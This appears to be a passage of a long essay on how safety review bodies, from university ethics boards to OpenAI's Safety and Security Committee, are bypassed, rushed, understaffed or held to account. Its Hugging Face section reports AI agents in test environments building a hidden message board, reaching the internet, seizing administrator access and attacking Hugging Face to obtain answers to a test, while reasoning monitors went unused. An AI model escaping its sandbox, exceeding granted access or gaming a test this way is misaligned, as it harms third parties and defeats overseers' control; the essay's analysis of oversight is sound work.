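Attempts to replicate the results have had mixed success. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (2020), Devine, Neumann and colleagues, including Levari, gave the dots and the research proposals to 60 younger and 60 older adults. The older adults widened their concepts less in both tasks, so committees of senior professors may be less prone to the effect. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports two experiments that replicated the colour effect. But in March 2026 a researcher posting as LukasRoeseler wrote in *Prevalence-induced concept change* that a supervised student had failed to replicate it with online participants.

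When people learn after each decision whether they were right, they tend to become less willing to report something as it gets rarer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal as the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. The same pattern appears in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), a meta-analysis of visual search studies, and in *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study of skin lesions.

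Most review bodies get feedback on only some of their decisions. They may hear if an approved project goes wrong, but they can't find out how a refused one would have gone. If the blood cell results carry over, a committee that approves forty AI models and hears of no disasters may be slower to recognise that the forty-first is dangerous. A committee that refuses forty doesn't get that reassurance, and may gradually become stricter, as the students with the itching plant did.

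### *The Costs of Ethics Creep*

Committees may also be strict because the burden falls on other people. *The Costs of Ethics Creep* (2026) analyses IRBs as bureaucratic units that, whatever their stated aims, have an incentive to impose burdens on others.

In *Science Is the Thing*, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) argue that IRBs now try to eliminate all risk, along with any possible criticism of the institution. A board that eliminated all risk could approve nothing. In one of their examples, Evan Morris asked Yale's IRB in 2020 to let an existing study use a new PET scanner that had replaced an old one. A committee member told him he would need another committee's approval if he also meant to replace any MRI scanners, which he had not proposed. According to the paper, every such remark requires a formal reply from the researcher and another evaluation by the board. The paper's evidence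 is mostly anecdotes, several of them the authors' own.

*The Costs of Ethics Creep* predicts several effects on research as a whole:

- Studies become more expensive and less good, so researchers produce less knowledge and there is less demand for it.
- The system changes who does research and makes decisions more bureaucratic, in ways that harm its quality and integrity.
- Researchers' choice of topics and methods becomes distorted, as does how often they independently repeat studies.

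It adds that overreach tends to reinforce itself because of "asymmetric accountability", a term that would describe the official's position in the model.

The abstract predicts these effects and calls for them to be quantified, but reports no measurements. The available figures concern the review process more than its effects on science. They include the 77 days in New South Wales and the staff of Northwestern University's IRB, which grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007, according to Astral Codex Ten. That growth fits the theory, but fear of a federal shutdown explains it at least as well.

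Federal oversight of unfunded research ended in March 2026, which helps distinguish between the two explanations. Universities should now review fewer unfunded studies if they mainly feared the regulator, but about as many as before if boards expand because others bear the burden. Fear of lawsuits could also keep the number of reviews up, so a fall would be more informative than no change.

### When frequent refusal is right

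A committee that refuses almost everything may still be right. Suppose *B* stays at 10 but *L* is 1,000,000, because the model might help somebody start an epidemic. The release threshold falls to about 0.001%. If the committee sees 100 models, each with a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, it should block them all, even though about 99 would have been harmless. Every refusal would be correct given what the committee knew, although critics could call this a 99% error rate.

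A reviewer can use the same arithmetic to justify refusing anything, because a large enough imagined loss outweighs any benefit, and nobody can measure a probability of one in 100,000 with a few weeks of tests. Someone who wanted to block a poetry generator could give it a 0.01% chance of ending civilisation, and the formula would justify refusing it. So the reviewer needs to explain how the disaster would happen, and which result suggests that this model makes it more likely. Benefits can be vast too. If a model might prevent an epidemic as bad as the one it might cause, *B* equals *L* and the threshold is 50%.

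How easily the company can undo a release also affects the threshold. Suppose a company that runs a model on its own servers could withdraw it quickly enough to limit the loss to 90. If it published the weights instead, the loss might reach 990, and the threshold would fall from 10% to 1%. A committee that put the chance of harm at 5% in both cases could approve the first release and refuse the second.

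A refusal is usually easier to reverse than an approval, because the company can still release the model next month. This is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is permanent. But the benefits lost by waiting can be permanent too, as they were for the patients who died before the ISIS-2 results came out.

### Commercial pressure

At an AI company, everybody can see the benefits lost when reviewers block or delay a launch. The launch has a date, a revenue forecast and a team that has worked on it for months, and customers may threaten to leave, as some did over GPT-6.1 Astra. The people a model might harm aren't at the meeting, and most of them don't know it concerns them. A safety reviewer may dread an accident as much as any IRB member does, but the company that profits from the release pays the reviewer's salary. Commercial pressure therefore moves company reviewers towards the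 launch manager's threshold. It can also rush testing, which leaves them with a poor estimate of *p*.

Competition gives reviewers a respectable argument for leniency. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model. Blocking this one would then prevent only a fifth of the expected harm, so *L* is effectively 18 instead of 90. If *B* is still 10, the threshold rises from 10% to about 36%. But the rival's model would also bring the public most of the same benefits, so for the public *B* falls to 2 and the threshold returns to 10%, or 2 ÷ (2 + 18). The higher threshold makes sense only for the company, which wants to earn the 10 itself. If every company reasons this way, each will release models that all of them would have blocked if they had no rivals.

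Commercial pressure makes companies more careful about harms that fall on them than about harms that fall on others. If a chatbot tells a tasteless joke, the company gets the bad headlines, so its reviewers feel the whole loss. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, most of the loss falls on the patients. A review committee can therefore spend three rounds on a disclaimer and none on a test involving a hospital's network, even if nobody on the committee decided that disclaimers matter more.

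## How a review body loses its force

Commercial pressure can also keep reviewers from applying their standards, even if the standards themselves don't change. Managers can launch without consulting the reviewers, give them false information, rush them, understaff them, rewrite their rules or disband them. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because a lawsuit and a serious security breach have exposed more of its internal affairs than outsiders usually see. Other companies may have similar unreported cases.

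### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India who used its Bing search engine, without telling them and without the safety board's clearance. OpenAI had advised against the test. This account comes from Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation The New Yorker published in April 2026. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the tests had used GPT-4.

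If this is right, OpenAI gave good advice and Microsoft ignored it. But OpenAI's directors had no reliable way of finding out. Either Altman knew about the test and didn't mention it at the meeting, or he didn't know that Microsoft was showing OpenAI's unreleased model to the public.

When a launch bypasses a review board, the board's files still look in order because they contain only the launches that people submitted. To catch the test of GPT-4 in India, the board needed a list of every model then answering real users to compare with its list of cleared models. Microsoft's engineers must have known which models they were running. A monthly comparison would have shown that GPT-4 was in use but not cleared.

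### The claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review

In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said her concern was that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite.

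The expert was only asked to assume that the lawyer's contention was true, and a lawyer's contention is not evidence. Murati also said that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they removed him in 2023. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His statement is a general defense of his character and does not explain the GPT-4 Turbo release.

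A false assurance is harder to detect than a bypass, because the people who believe it think they are following the rules. An executive who hears that a model is exempt has no reason to look for a missing approval. One simple precaution is to recognise an exemption only if whoever granted it sends the review body a signed note giving the reason. Under that rule, if the lawyer's account is correct, GPT-4 Turbo would have had neither a review nor a note, and a routine check of the records could have shown that both were missing.

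OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework somewhat weakens the company's review body, the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group's participation so that it cannot "filibuster". That is a fair reason, since the group could otherwise block a launch by never discussing it. But the same clause also lets leaders skip the group when they are in a hurry, with no duty to record why. A deadline for the group's advice would have prevented such delays without letting leaders bypass the group.

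### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the first major model to go through the company's new tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Testers then compressed the tests into one week, despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described it to the Post.

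A member of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged the timing had been "squeezed". The team had done dry runs and had human evaluators standing by in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

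The fallback was sensible because it let the leaders keep their date even if the new version failed. It helped the Safety Advisory Group less, which was warned that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Reviewers with little time can read a scorecard, but they can't easily ask testers to repeat an odd result. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and no evidence has emerged that it should have failed, but a pass after one crowded week gave OpenAI less reason for confidence than a pass after a month would have. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

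The party invitation was a warning sign. OpenAI could have shown its directors the problem by recording when leaders set the launch date, when testers received the final model, and when the Safety Advisory Group received the results. If leaders set the date first and the group gets the results just before launch, reviewers are working to a schedule they didn't set, whatever the results are.

### The Hugging Face incident

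As far as the public record shows, nobody told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) what happened at the company between May and July 2026 until the damage was done. The committee could therefore miss it without anyone rushing or deceiving them.

On 12 May, during a training run, an AI agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's isolated test machines could reach, and agents began using the store as a message board. On 26 May an agent found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. This was the first time someone could have told the SSC that models were getting out of their isolated environments, but there is no public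 sign that anyone did.

On 26 June agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory. Not For Private Gain reports that the next day OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Again, there is no record of a report to the SSC.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which accidentally wiped the message board. The leaders of this response did not know about the board or understand its significance, although the other team had seen it more than a month earlier. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The restart needed an outsider's questions more than any other decision in this story, because the company had just repaired a fault without knowing its cause. It is unclear whether the SSC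 heard about the restart or could have stopped an internal test.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which they suspected had answers to the test they were stuck on. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July they ran code on its servers and stole credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the attack the next day.

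OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July in a statement that contains the earliest known reference to the SSC in the affair. The company said it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls it was introducing. It later added that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident, and that OpenAI would discuss the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

The committee became involved ten weeks after the first message and about eight weeks after an employee could have raised the alarm. It may have learned more than the public record shows, since its proceedings are confidential. One innocent explanation for its silence is that the people who saw the early signs didn't understand them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the incident primarily as a security issue,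 and only later as a case of models using illegitimate means to solve hard tasks. That might explain why safety researchers were slow to get involved, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving out the committee, whose name includes both "safety" and "security".

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra precautions followed. Their worry was well founded, because OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring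 system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

Outsiders have had little chance to learn who told whom. OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins with the restart, after all the early warnings. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), more than two dozen members of Congress asked what rules OpenAI had for escalating such incidents to its leaders and whether staff had followed them, but did not ask about the SSC.

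An incident register that the committee could read without an executive's permission would have revealed the problem in time. If staff had been required to record every case of a model reaching the internet without authorisation, however trivial it seemed, they would have entered the late-May sighting about six weeks before the attack. A committee member who then saw a second entry in June and a crash in July could have asked whether the events were connected, which nobody at OpenAI did.

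OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. When a severe alert goes off, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This leaves the decision to people who are on duty and watching, which suits fast-moving agents much better than waiting for a committee. But OpenAI's August account of these changes does not mention the SSC, so it is unclear when responders or their managers have to inform it.

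### The SSC's members and staff

Even a well-informed committee needs somebody to go through the information. The SSC's members are all part-time board members. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, largely to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive.

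At ten seconds each, going through the agents' 70,000 messages and files from a single incident would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Kolter's expertise in machine learning wouldn't shorten that much. The committee would have to rely on summaries from the company, and the people who wrote them would decide what to include.

The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract that sets out the details is secret. OpenAI may be lending the SSC its own safety staff. That would be better than nothing, but those employees would return to managers whose decisions they had been checking. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company in *Musk v. Altman* as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".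 He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not reflect his view of the SSC, but it leaves out the committee's power to halt a release.

Starving a review body of resources is the easiest of these failures to detect from outside, because detecting it requires only a few numbers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the committee's funding, staff and access to the company's technology, with figures that readers can compare from year to year. Publishing the hours members spend on the work would also be useful.

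### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two sets of safety rules. The company itself enforces the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The newer framework is, as critics say, a watered-down version of the older one in the parts that matter most for internal testing, but not in every part.

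| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of the public | Not tracked | Included, with methods still exploratory |
| Internal use | Covers major new agents that OpenAI uses only internally | Covers externally deployed models, and "in some cases" internal ones that might evade oversight |
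| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a model warrants it and testing is available and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Duty to stop | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy a model while its remaining risk is unacceptable |

The newer framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of harm, probably because it follows the law's definitions. The two versions differ little on outside testing, since the older one also gave OpenAI wide discretion. The serious gaps concern internal use and the duty to stop. The Hugging Face attack might fall within the newer framework's exception for evading oversight, but a company's lawyers could argue at length over what "in some cases" means. Only OpenAI enforces the rule against continuing to develop a Critical model without adequate safeguards.

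The duty to stop has already been tested in an awkward case. OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version contained no safeguards for such a model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier and still had not updated the framework. OpenAI can reply that it paused a lot of work in August and worked out stronger safeguards before continuing, which is arguably what the rule required, since the rule does not specify where the company must write the safeguards down. But reviewers had no standard, agreed in advance, for judging Astra, and OpenAI was already planning to release it soon.

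A company can also weaken a rule by interpreting it narrowly. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The members of Congress wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI released such a model without those safeguards, on the grounds that it couldn't act autonomously for long periods. That month, the company acknowledged that it lacked robust tests of that ability. Critics said that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently the same model, broke California's law, which OpenAI disputed. A requirement will not stop many releases if it applies only to models with an ability that nobody can reliably measure.

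Outsiders can spot a rewritten rule by comparing the old and new texts, and OpenAI made this easier in April 2025 by publishing a list of its changes. When a company reinterprets a rule, the text stays the same, so outsiders could detect the change only if the company published its reading of the disputed rule when it first relied on that reading, along with the Safety Advisory Group's opinion.

OpenAI has announced further precautions since September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, and said that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. In November, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model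 safeguards after security incident* (2026). Both measures address the weaknesses that the agents exploited. But OpenAI can drop them as easily as it adopted them if it keeps them out of the framework that California enforces.

### Google's ethics council and OpenAI's safety teams

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before its first meeting, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. Google lost some advice and a good deal of credibility, but the council never had the power to stop a release.

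OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023, worked on keeping far more advanced AI under human control. Its two leaders, Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and by that summer OpenAI had distributed the team's work among other teams. Later that year it also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, including the concentration of power in a few companies. Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that OpenAI had offered people the chance to find other jobs within the company. She left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

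Although neither team was a review body, reviewers depend on such people to tell them what to test for. The Safety Advisory Group could keep all its powers and still lose the colleagues who would have raised the hardest questions. When a company closes a team, it usually announces that the work will continue elsewhere. An outsider can check this by asking for the name of the person now responsible for each of its projects, and asking again six months later.

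### Telling reform from hollowing out

Some of these changes might have been improvements. Review bodies do accumulate pointless duties, and a company that could never narrow its reviewers' remit would be stuck with every mistake it had ever made. Four questions help to separate sensible reform from hollowing out:

- Can somebody who does not answer to the launch team still stop the gravest harm the body was created to prevent?
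- Did the company announce the change, with reasons, before it had a particular release to get through?
- If the work moved elsewhere, was the new arrangement running before the old one ended?
- Do the reviewers still have the time, staff and information to find a serious problem?

The first question matters most because if the answer is no, the body has lost its force, even if everyone involved meant well. A suspicious date or a missing explanation is only a reason to investigate further.

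The 2017 decision to take oral history out of the Common Rule does well on all four criteria. IRBs could still refuse a dangerous drug trial and had more time to review medical research, and the government had consulted the public. The 2026 removal of the federal box does slightly worse, because a privately funded surgical trial might lose the only outside body with power over it.

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is harder to judge, but on balance it was a reform, though a rather incomplete one. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning. It said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which seems reasonable for a framework about mass death. It also came to rely more on automated tests so that it could release models more often. That could easily have made rushed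 testing like GPT-4o's single week permanent, but the Safety Advisory Group kept the right to ask for deeper investigation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version "clearly better" than the old one, which had a single sentence on alignment, but still found it underspecified and "totally inadequate".

The rewrite still has a clause that could do a lot of damage, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, since outsiders would at least know when to start asking questions. But if each company promises only to be a little safer than its worst competitor, they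 can all end up lowering their safeguards.

OpenAI left its older framework in force when it published the Frontier Governance Framework. Axios reported that the company kept many Astra and cybersecurity projects paused that August until they met a tougher security standard, so the older rules evidently still affected its decisions. But if OpenAI updates only the new, legally binding framework, the older one's duty to halt development will gradually lose its force, even if nobody decides to abolish it.

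The GPT-4o review fails the fourth question, but only for one launch. OpenAI admitted the problem and promised more time, and a company can recover from a single rushed review. But two years later, executives answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release date, which suggests that the recovery was partial. Outsiders can't tell whether closing the two research teams fails the third question. OpenAI passed Superalignment's work to other teams, but Campbell's testimony doesn't make clear whether anyone took over AGI Readiness's work.

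The same criterion applies to the invented committee that spent three rounds on a disclaimer and none on the hospital test. Suppose the chief executive removes disclaimers, jokes and headings from its remit, and gives it the test logs and an engineer to read them. That would narrow the committee's work but let it stop more problems. Now suppose he instead removes internal testing from its remit because the reviews slow down his researchers. He could describe either change in a memo as focusing the committee on what matters, but after the second, its members wouldn't learn about the hospital test until the agent had been released.

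## Whom a review body answers to, and for what

A chief executive who can remove disclaimers from a review committee's remit can usually remove internal testing too. Someone with the power to stop a committee from being petty can also use it to make the committee ineffective, so it matters who holds that power and what they may use it for.

### Four questions about accountability

We can judge how accountable a review body is by asking who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. For IRBs the answers are fairly clear. A board and its university answer to OHRP, the federal oversight office, for following the Common Rule, and the government can halt the university's research if they don't. But when the government did this around 2000, it was for lax review and poor records, not for refusing harmless studies. A board can be highly accountable and still overreach if it doesn't also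 have to answer for unnecessary refusals.

It is less clear whom OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) answers to, and for what. Its members sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they presumably answer to their fellow directors, and the foundation has to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The 2025 agreements do mention safety, but they require the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. A director could sincerely argue that getting the next model sooner benefits humanity and so serves the mission.

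It is unclear what would happen to a member of OpenAI's safety committee who did the job badly. The other directors could probably replace them, but OpenAI has not published the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked for it.

Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency, answerability and control. Suppose a committee delays a coding agent by a month. It is transparent if it publishes its minutes, even if it doesn't have to reply to anyone who reads them. It is answerable if it has to give a director its reasons on request. It is accountable only if a poor answer also has consequences, such as a new procedure or a new chair. If the chief executive can order the release anyway, he has control, and the committee's reasons no longer matter much.

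### The central dilemma

The fear that holding reviewers to account will disarm them rests on a short argument:

1. A review body that can stop releases can misuse that power.
2. Only someone with power over the body can correct the misuse.
3. Inside a company, the people with that power want releases.
4. So every correction weakens the body.

Anyone who has read about IRBs and film boards will accept the opening claim. The rest of the argument is more doubtful.

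### Correcting reviewers without commanding them

Publicity can correct reviewers without anyone overruling them. It was apparently what persuaded OHRP to drop its objections to Peter Pronovost's hospital checklist.

In Sweden, a council of senior judges gives a public opinion on whether a bill is legally sound before parliament votes on it. As Rosenbacke and colleagues explain, the judges cannot stop the bill, but a government that ignores their opinion must do so openly. An AI company could let a similar panel comment on its review committee's refusals without letting it overturn them.

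Outsiders can hold a company to its word in the same way. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group has no authority over OpenAI, but it could complain because the promise was public. Its complaint carries more weight because California can fine a company for breaking such promises.

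Publicity works best when someone with power might be paying attention. It also depends on reviewers giving reasons. The Lord Chamberlain's office censored plays for 231 years without having to explain its decisions.

### Overseers who do not want the release

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have very different legal structures, and concludes that all three resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. That is too sweeping, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, and Anthropic postponed its next training run eleven days after Lévesque's report came out. But managers wanted to wait in both cases, so her conclusion may still be right when reviewers object and managers don't.

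The OpenAI Foundation is not a disinterested overseer either. It owns about a quarter of the company, according to Claims Journal (2026), a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, so a successful launch gives the foundation more to spend on curing diseases. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Two other new directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

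The attorneys general are better placed. They earn nothing from a release, and the 2025 agreements give them regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and allow the hiring of experts at the foundation's expense. California's office is also investigating the Hugging Face incident. But the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions the office won. A state that wants to keep a large employer has some reason to be lenient with it.

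That interest is still much weaker than a product manager's interest in next week's launch. An attorney general could ask the SSC about a petty delay without hoping to see the model released sooner, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do the same at Anthropic. Neither could examine every refusal, but both could look for a pattern in the refusals once a year.

### Reviewing how a decision was made

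Even an overseer who wants a release can correct reviewers without taking away their power to block it, if the overseer may examine only how they reached their decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left their critics alone. If a committee ignored a relevant test, the overseer could make it consider the test and decide again, but the committee could still refuse the release.

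For example, when Yale's IRB brought up MRI scanners that Evan Morris had not proposed to replace, an overseer could have told the board to stick to his actual proposal, without deciding whether the study was safe. The board would still have had everything it needed to stop a dangerous study.

Asking a review body to explain a decision can become a way of overruling it. A director who returns the same refusal four times for "further explanation" has overruled it by wearing the reviewers down. A company could let an overseer return each decision only once, though a full system of deadlines and appeals needs more than that limit.

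The argument is therefore wrong that every correction weakens a committee. Some make it stronger, because reviewers who have to give good reasons are harder to dismiss as obstructive. In 2023 OpenAI's directors used their authority to fire Sam Altman but gave few public reasons. He was reinstated within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

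On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It also removed its chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. The other members besides Altman were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work, but it gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023).

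Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Fortune (2023) reported that by 20 November more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They wrote in a letter that the directors did "not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Sutskever also signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

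OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. While negotiating his return, Altman asked Microsoft executives for their views on possible new directors, according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

Nobody inside OpenAI had the formal power to overrule the directors, and the directors behaved as if they owed nobody an explanation. But they depended on employees who could leave and on an investor who could hire those employees. The employees and the investor had no right to demand the directors' reasons and no duty to listen to them, yet they could punish the directors severely.

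The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, found that concerns about product safety or security had not prompted Altman's dismissal. The case still matters for safety review because the directors' complaint was about the information they received, and directors can't judge a release without information they trust. McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to Piedmont Exedra.

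### What fuller reasons might have changed

The directors did not make public all their reasons for firing Altman. Sutskever had given the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In May 2024, six months after Altman returned, Toner revealed that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

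Nadella testified that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice" and that the directors could have told him about the incidents behind it, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Specific incidents would have given him something to check. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", and specific incidents would have given employees more to weigh against that claim than a single sentence about candour.

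Writing out their reasons might also have changed the directors' decision. Much of Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the technology chief, and he later testified that he had not checked several claims with the people they concerned. He also called the process rushed. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of WilmerHale's findings, the board acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. A director drafting a page of reasons would soon have noticed which accusations came from only one person. The board might then have investigated further and built a stronger case, or chosen a step short of dismissal.

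Fuller reasons would probably have slowed the reversal or changed its terms, but not prevented it. According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed a letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. A list of Altman's failings would not have removed that fear. Whatever Altman had done, Nadella still had an investment to protect. Detailed reasons could also have exposed the executives who had complained about Altman, and he might soon be their boss again.

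WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal is an example of judging how a decision was made. After dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, the firm criticised the board's haste but found that the dismissal was within its broad discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required it. OpenAI had already reversed the decision, so the review could not show whether a decision can stand when the way it was made is criticised. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2023). The company released only the summary, as OODAloop (2024) reported, so the old board's critics got an account of its faults that outsiders could not check.

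### The secrecy of the SSC's proceedings

If the SSC refused to release a flagship model, it would face many of the same employees and investors, as well as Microsoft. Most of them would know very little about its record. Kolter would not tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release. The first figures came from his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which was about something else, and without it the public might still not have them.

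There are good reasons for some secrecy. The explanation for a delay may describe a weakness that engineers haven't fixed, which could help an attacker. Staff may also speak more frankly if their words won't appear in a newspaper. Disclosure would tell OpenAI's competitors about unreleased models, and because the company is planning a stock market listing, news of a refusal could affect its share price.

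These are grounds for withholding reasons, at least for a while, but they hardly apply to a count. If OpenAI announced that the SSC had reviewed nine models in a year, delayed two and refused none, an attacker would gain nothing. Kolter has already given a partial count in open court without naming the models. A monthly figure might let competitors work out which model was in trouble, but an annual one would mostly avoid that problem.

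Publishing a count without the reasons is a modest form of transparency. Readers could not tell whether the two delays were wise, but they could notice if the number fell to zero in a year with many incidents, and ask why. Not For Private Gain calls for much more disclosure, including when and how the committee used its powers and what part it played in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack.

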